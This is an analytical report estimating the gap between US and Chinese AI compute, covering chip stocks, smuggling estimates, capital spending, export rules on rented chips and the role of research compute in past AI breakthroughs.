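To compare different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's part by adding up every way Chinese companies get chips:

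| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also reached about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk thinks the agreement suggests that both estimates may be on the right track, but it is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude. A reader's comment under the article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, as it usually does in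 Chinese statistics, it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the chips rented abroad.

Smuggling is hard to measure because only the cases that are discovered become known. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single criminal case against executives of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. The first adds up the chips reported missing in indictments and by journalists, and assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

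The ratio between the countries depends on whether a chip belongs to its owner, its location or its user:

| What counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies own, leaving out smuggled ones | 71% of the world total | Just over 5% | About 14 |
| Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones | About 14 million | 2.8 million | About 5 |

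The Chinese figure in the top row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The American figure in that row covers only the five largest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the shares by location, which are based on customs records and include chips that China makes itself. The bottom row uses ChinaTalk's total and assumes 72% of the 20 million chips were in the United States. ChinaTalk's 90% range gives a ratio of 3 to 8 for that row.

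The low end of Lin's estimate slightly overstates the gap between the two countries' stocks of chips, and the high end greatly overstates it. If the US stock were 100 times China's, China would have about 140,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than it has bought legally.

The gap is probably growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, which is more than two thirds of ChinaTalk's total for China.

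### Chips that suit delivery better than research

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Inference, or running a model for users, often depends more on how quickly the chip reads from its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

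Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each H20 counted as one H100, which might be reasonable for inference, the Chinese total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. China is therefore closer to the United States in its capacity to serve users than in its capacity to train models. This gives Lin's complaint a cause unrelated to managers' priorities, since a lab that owns many H20s will use them to serve customers.

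### Capital spending by the largest companies

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four companies' plans come to about $740 billion.

The Chinese total is harder to estimate. Tencent spent about $12 billion in the first half of 2026, and will reach about $27 billion for the year if it keeps up its second-quarter pace. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, or about $23 billion. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years, which averages about $18 billion a year. Together these come to $68 billion, and the American companies are spending about 11 times as much. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures are old plans that both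 companies may have exceeded. If the three Chinese companies are spending $100 billion, the American companies are spending about 7 times as much.

Capital spending also pays for offices, warehouses and power equipment, and a dollar of it buys different amounts of compute in the two countries. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei. The B300 costs about $40,000 and delivers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming the 950DT costs $20,000. The two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, so the 950DT is a much worse buy for training than for some kinds of inference.

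Whole data centres also cost more per unit of compute in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, or $79,000 each. Worldwide, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which implies an average of at most $43,000 each. Part of the difference is that Horinger's chips are older. The site also needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's data centres need about 1.1. Smuggled Nvidia chips also cost up to twice the normal price.

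For these reasons the spending ratio understates the gap in new chips. But it also overstates the gap by leaving out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, in Malaysia for example, because rent is a running cost and not capital spending. Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, but largely from American companies whose capital spending is already in the comparison.

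American companies can also draw on more revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

### Individual labs

The disclosed gaps between labs are wider. Denain and Wu put spending on research compute at $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and at $216 million for Zhipu and $141 million for MiniMax over roughly comparable years. OpenAI therefore spent 23 times as much as Zhipu and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Using the higher figure in MiniMax's prospectus lowers the ratio between OpenAI and MiniMax to 28.

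OpenAI spent $10.6 billion on compute in 2025, about 56 times MiniMax's annual rate for that year and 29 times Zhipu's. These ratios compare spending, and a Chinese lab with weaker chips or software probably gets less computation per dollar.

The uncertainty about DeepSeek's compute is about as wide as Lin's whole range. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. If DeepSeek had only its known chips, equivalent to roughly 5,200 H100s, OpenAI had 74 times as much compute. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, all as fast as an H100, OpenAI had about 8 times as much.

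MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek are all much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, whose labs may be far closer to OpenAI in compute. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance publishes enough to calculate a ratio, but China's total compute limits how much they could have. At the end of 2025, the median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI added up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, with 1.7 million for OpenAI. Their total is more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for everyone in China, including advertisers and cloud customers.

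### Who uses the rest of the chips

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much any one lab uses, because most AI chips are used outside the large labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five large American labs together probably used less than half.

The uncertainty comes partly from the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs used about 38% of them. If it is six months, 12 million were running and their share was about half.

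Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their labs have to share it with the rest of each company. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running Gemini models for business customers. Meta needs many chips to choose which posts and ads people see. Elsewhere, smaller developers train their own models, companies run models that anyone can download, and researchers use chips for biology, robotics, images and sound.

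American labs therefore face some of the same competition for chips that Lin described at Alibaba. But OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world total grew threefold. If the two companies kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would double their share in about two and a half years. The gap between the leading American labs and their Chinese rivals could then widen even if the ratio between the two countries' total compute stayed the same.

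### Whether the total or the split matters more

The two differences in Lin's remark, in total compute and in how labs divide it, multiply each other. If $T$ is a country's total compute and $s$ is the share it devotes to exploration, then

$$\frac{\text{US exploration}}{\text{Chinese exploration}}=\frac{T_{US}}{T_{China}}\times\frac{s_{US}}{s_{China}}$$

Suppose the United States devotes 60% of its compute to exploration and China devotes 20%. Both shares are probably far too high, since 60% is near the low end of estimates for all research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the ratio between them affects the result.

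| US total compute compared with China's | Exploration gap with shares of 60% and 20% | Exploration gap with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 5 times |
| 7 times | 21 times | 7 times |
| 10 times | 30 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 300 times | 100 times |

The difference in totals widens the gap more than the difference in shares, which triples it in every row. Totals multiply it by at least 5, and by 100 at the top of Lin's range. If the United States had ten times as much compute in total, it would still have six times as much for exploration even if China stopped serving customers and used every chip to explore. The American share would have to fall to 2% to make the two countries equal if China's share stayed at 20%.

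According to the companies' published accounts, OpenAI spent roughly 30 times as much on compute in 2024 as either MiniMax or Zhipu did. Both Chinese companies used a larger share of their compute for research than OpenAI did, but this only slightly narrowed the gap in research compute, to about 28 times for MiniMax and 23 times for Zhipu.

How labs split their compute could matter more than how much they have if Chinese labs did almost no exploration. With a sevenfold gap in total compute, Chinese labs would have to devote less than 1.4% to exploration if American labs devoted 10%. No company publishes its exploration share, so this can't be ruled out. But if the Chinese share is low because delivery leaves little compute for exploration, more chips would raise both the share and the total.

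### How export rules limit China's total

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Nvidia kept selling there by designing slower chips that met each set of limits. The US government stopped sales of one of these chips, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but China then restricted H20 imports.

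On 15 January 2026, five days after the AGI-Next summit, a new American rule opened the way for sales to China of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials now consider each application individually instead of presuming they should refuse it. Sellers must show, among other things, that American customers have enough chips. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would also more than double ChinaTalk's total.

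However, TIME cites reports that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the Nvidia chips. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers, so its own policy causes some of the shortage that Lin's colleagues complained about.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally get around the restrictions by renting advanced chips. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, said in May guidance that selling these chips to Chinese-owned companies required a licence, even outside China. But another company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese lab.

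A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to stop this. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent remote computing in other countries from circumventing the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
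- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Otherwise they risk restrictions on future chip purchases.
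- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar speed. A Chinese lab could therefore still rent enough chips at one site for many small experiments, but not enough for a final training run of even that size.

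If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, ChinaTalk's estimate of their total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead would grow from about 5 times to 8 times. They may not lose all of it, because BIS can grant licences and some operators may ignore the rule. But data centres in Asia have already begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

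The same article, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot now takes about six months between major releases and expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. If the time between releases depended only on compute, a doubled interval would mean about half of the compute Moonshot uses to develop new models is abroad. But Moonshot could instead cut experiments to keep its releases on schedule, so the forecast doesn't show how much exploration it would give up.

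Chinese labs seem able to use chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because data takes longer to travel such distances. Training needs very fast connections between the chips inside a data centre, but engineers in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a response from Malaysia. Moonshot's forecast also makes little sense unless its overseas chips help to develop new models.

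Delays can have other causes. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and a new design. Zhipu says the model performs as well as models three or four times its size.

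### How many chips China can make

Chinese chipmakers cannot yet replace the chips that the rules keep out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much computing power. This gap in new production is well within Lin's range, unlike the gap in existing stocks.

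Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which stacks memory layers beside the processor so that data moves between them quickly. Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei is using up foreign HBM that it stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

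Huawei also depends on SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips into one system, up to 384 in its CloudMatrix compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. This helps, but it takes more chips and electricity to do the same work.

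Software further lowers the real performance of Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's prompt. Like the H20, it adds more to China's capacity to serve customers than to its capacity for research.

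## Whether more research compute makes a lab likelier to find the next paradigm

More compute probably improves a lab's chances of finding the next paradigm, but much less than proportionally. Past paradigms came from labs with plenty of chips, though not always from the lab with the most, and much of the early work took very little compute. Compute may be starting to matter more, because AI systems now do part of the research and running them takes chips.

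### Two models of discovery

In his AGI-Next talk, translated by ChinaTalk, Tang separated "scaling the known", which means adding data to proven methods, from "scaling the unknown", which means looking for new paradigms. More compute helps with scaling the known, but whether it helps a lab find new paradigms depends on how such discoveries are made.

If research is a search in which nobody can tell in advance which idea will succeed, a lab with more compute has a better chance of finding one that does because it can run more experiments. It can also run larger experiments, which may reveal successful ideas that small ones miss. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives this as one reason compute matters. It also cites AI pioneer Rich Sutton's observation that breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods that can use a lot of compute than from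 attempts to build human knowledge into a system.

Good ideas may be scarce, and a small experiment may be enough to recognise one. Liang told DeepSeek's investors roughly this. If so, extra chips help mainly after the discovery, and the lab with more people thinking about the right problem will find the next paradigm first.

One formula covers both models. Suppose that labs A and B are looking for the same discovery, that they differ only in their research compute $K$, and that each lab's rate of discovery is proportional to $K^\lambda$. The chance that A gets there first is

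$$P(A\text{ first})=\frac{K_A^{\lambda}}{K_A^{\lambda}+K_B^{\lambda}}$$

If λ is 1, doubling a lab's compute doubles its rate of discovery. If λ is 0, extra compute adds nothing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar parameter for research effort and calls it "stepping-on-toes", because people who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work. In the earlier example, the large lab had thirty times the small lab's research compute:

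| λ | Chance that the large lab is first |
|---|---|
| 1 (pure search) | 97% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 66% |
| 0 (pure ideas) | 50% |

There have been too few paradigms to measure λ for them directly. The available evidence covers smaller improvements, how labs spend their money, and a few famous cases.

### How much compute past improvements took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was.

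Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations on eight H100 chips. About half also needed no more computing operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A quarter needed almost none because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them required many chips for a short time. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in rival countries.

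But these requirements are growing quickly. Among improvements that took a significant amount of computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Under the new American rule, a Chinese company can rent only about 760 at one site without a licence.

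Even so, a project using 10²⁴ operations would cost only about $1.9 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. By Denain and Wu's figures, Zhipu spent about $190 million in a year on research compute other than final training runs, enough for about 100 such projects. OpenAI's $4.5 billion in 2024 would pay for about 2,400. If one project in twenty succeeds, Zhipu would get about five improvements a year and OpenAI about 120. Zhipu can therefore afford to search for the next paradigm, but if the search model is right, it will seldom be the first to find it.

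Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts that never reached a paper, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. He also had to leave out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and he didn't cover reinforcement learning. Most of the 36 methods are refinements, and only a few, such as the Transformer, changed what everyone else built.

### Gains that appear only in large models

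Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of at most 29 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

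They then compared the two designs at increasing sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. These two changes made up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, counting each doubling of efficiency equally.

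Results from small experiments don't always hold for large models. In 2020 a team that included Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a rule for how much data a model of a given size needs. Later researchers found that the rule recommended too little data for large models, partly because the team had experimented on models that were too small.

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted trends to published results from past models and found that improvements of this kind had contributed very little.

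If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a lab with few chips could test a great idea and discard it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that tried it only at the smaller size would probably drop it. But if the gain grows steadily with each factor of ten, it reaches 1.4 times at 10²¹ and nearly 1.9 times at 10²². A run of 10²² operations costs about $19,000, so Zhipu or MiniMax could easily do a series of runs up to that size and notice the trend.

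So gains that grow smoothly are a problem for a student with one chip but not for a Chinese AI company. A method that doesn't work at all until the model is good would be much harder to find. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is partly like this, because the model has to get some answers right before there is anything to reinforce.

### What universities could contribute

Tang hoped that universities would do some of the exploring, now that they have perhaps a tenth as many chips as industry. Barnett's results suggest that they could do so in many kinds of research. Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $140,000, which a well-funded professor could afford. A university with a tenth of Zhipu's research compute could run about 1,200 H100s all year, slightly more than Barnett's projected median for 2028.

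Lin recalled that in 2023 a younger colleague urged him to release the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen because many master's and doctoral students could not afford to run experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version. The colleague argued that releasing the smaller model would help them graduate on time.

Universities also have no cloud customers, so their research doesn't compete with delivery for chips, the conflict Lin described. But many research groups share those chips, and each wants to publish its own paper. A university is therefore better placed to invent a method and test it on small models than to find out whether it works in a very large one.

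### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

China has many capable AI researchers, so it matters whether a lab can replace experiments with people who think harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They combined research compute $K$ and labour $L$ into a single quantity, research effort:

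$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Suppose the two inputs start equal in amount and importance, and a lab doubles its researchers without adding chips. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises by about 47%. If σ is close to zero, it barely rises, because the new researchers have no chips to run their experiments on.

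Whitfill and Wu got both of those values for σ from the same data. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Then they looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

The two estimates differ because they measure the input differently. The first uses units of compute, which became much cheaper over the decade. Labs shifted their spending from wages towards compute, as companies do when one input can replace the other, and the resulting estimate is 2.58. The second uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on these experiments. This suggests that labs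 couldn't replace them with more staff, and the resulting estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

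Whether extra researchers can make up for less compute may depend on the stage of research. They can help choose among ideas and test them on small models, but they can't replace the compute needed to confirm that an idea works in a very large one.

### Three past discoveries

Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in 2017. By Barnett's estimate, all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 could do the same work in a day and a half, for about $75. The paper lists a competing translation system from Facebook that used nearly four times as many operations as all of those experiments, for English to French alone. Google had more computers than almost anyone, but the work required very little of that capacity. Google was also building products, and one of them, its translation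 service, gave the researchers an obvious problem to work on.

Large-scale pretraining had several inventors. In early 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and the University of Washington showed that a model pretrained on ordinary text did better on many language tasks. OpenAI's first GPT model followed that June and took about a month to train on eight chips. OpenAI then scaled the idea up much further than anyone else. Training GPT-3, in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly 8,000 times as many as the Transformer paper. Google had more compute in total and was also training large language models, but its largest published one had 11 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. OpenAI had no commercial product until it sold access to GPT-3, the year after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company.

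OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, when ChatGPT already had more than 200 million weekly users. Parts of the idea behind it dated from 2022, when Google researchers showed that models solve more problems if they write out the steps, and a group from Stanford and Google trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own successful reasoning. When o1 came out, OpenAI had a large research budget, but Google owned more AI chips than any other company.

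| Discovery | Found by | Compute | Compared with rivals | Busy with products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for the paper | Less than a competing system, though Google was very rich in compute | Yes |
| Large-scale pretraining | OpenAI, 2018–2020 | Eight chips for the first GPT, 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 | Google had more in total but put less into one such model | No |
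| Reasoning models | OpenAI, 2024 | Perhaps $400,000 to $11 million for the added training, plus unknown experiments | Google probably had more in total | Yes |

Of the three discoveries, pretraining best supports Lin's view. A lab with no customers put an unusual share of its chips into one uncertain project and beat Google, a richer company. Pretraining supports Yao's view equally well, since Google could have taken the same risk and didn't. The other two discoveries show that a company can find something new while serving an enormous number of users.

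The cases also suggest that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to find the next paradigm, but that having the most chips doesn't reliably put it first. Small groups tried early versions of both pretraining and reasoning, but it took a lab with plenty of compute to show how far each could go. Three successes are weak evidence, though, and they leave out every expensive project that failed. The minimum also rises over time. GPT-3's training run would cost about $600,000 at today's prices, while GPT-4.5's cost roughly $400 million.

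### What changed in 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the prices used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $185 million, or 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

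Some of this progress comes from pretraining, the oldest method in use, rather than from new paradigms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measure of how badly its models predict text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Li's estimate at AGI-Next that pretraining had yielded 70 to 80% of its gains now looks too pessimistic. This faster progress also gives labs a reason to spend additional compute on a proven method.

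*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data by a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

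This is some evidence that labour can replace compute, if the work of AI systems counts as labour. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and Anthropic may also have been running more experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. If Anthropic is right, some of its lead is knowledge that a competitor with fewer chips could use.

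*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested more directly whether AI can save experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used their best attempt at each as the standard.

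Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. On these problems, using it instead of the best expert was like having a chip 2.3 times as fast. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two older models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the test may not require invention. The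 results show that AI can make the search for refinements more efficient, but they provide little evidence about new paradigms.

### When inference becomes research

An AI system that designs experiments or writes code needs chips, just as a chatbot does. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore divide research into three main inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute for the AI systems that help the researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much any lab spends on inference for AI systems that assist research.

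This makes it harder to separate delivery from next-generation research, as Lin did. The same chip can run the same model for a customer in the afternoon and for a researcher at night. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log internal inference separately from external inference and from research and development. With such a log, outsiders could see how much of a lab's inference serves its own researchers.

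Some Chinese labs might benefit from using chips like Nvidia's H20, which suit inference better than training, to run AI researchers as well as to serve customers. Those AI researchers could then think longer before each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested longer thinking between experiments with an older model, Claude Opus 5.0. It raised the model's efficiency 1.38-fold and the total cost by 53%, although the range for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

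The quality of the AI doing the research also matters, which favours whoever has the best model. Suppose a Chinese lab relies on its own models, which are six months behind. If AI researchers' efficiency doubles every three months, the lab needs four times as much compute for experiments to get the same result, on top of any shortage it already has. Because the trend is uncertain, the multiple could be anywhere from about 2 to 12.

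AI researchers may also increase the demand for experiments, because they propose experiments faster than people do. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a lab that adds thousands of AI researchers without adding chips for experiments will soon have a long queue of untested ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic can buy more compute when it runs short, and a lack of compute may limit a Chinese lab much sooner.

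## How fast followers catch up, and what being first is worth

Finding a new paradigm first may bring only a few months' lead. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released the first ones, and the best Chinese models have usually been about half a year behind the best American ones. But a short lead can earn a lot of money, and American companies are trying to make theirs last longer.

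### Three ways to lead

At AGI-Next, Li asked about the world's most advanced AI company. A company could deserve that description by finding a paradigm first, having the best model later, or earning the most from AI.

The first company to release a new kind of model can lose the lead in capability to another company. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, but by the end of March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. OpenAI regained first place 16 days later with o3.

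Zhipu has a strong model but little revenue. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and concluded in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's.

### Why following takes less compute

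In the earlier example, each test of a risky idea used 20 units of compute and had a 5% chance of success. A lab that explores on its own needs 20 tests on average, or 400 units, to find an idea that works. A follower that knows which idea worked needs only 20 units, and the small lab has enough compute for that. Often the follower knows only that something worked. If clues narrow the possibilities to four equally likely ideas, it needs 2.5 tests on average, or 50 units.

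Followers can get such clues from published papers and rivals' outputs, and Denain and Wu also mention rumours and studying how a rival's model behaves. Followers can also hire people from rival labs. Someone who changes labs, as Yao did, may know which ideas failed as well as which succeeded, even if a contract limits what they can reveal. Denain and Wu's comparison of company budgets was too small to show how much followers save.

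Methods also improve while a follower waits. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which took less than a hundredth as many operations to train and scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, so the compute saved by waiting is probably less than this gap.

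### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, but kept the details secret and hid the models' full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published its R1 model 130 days later, along with a description of how it had trained the model.

| Model | Release date in Epoch's data | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
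| OpenAI's o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 |

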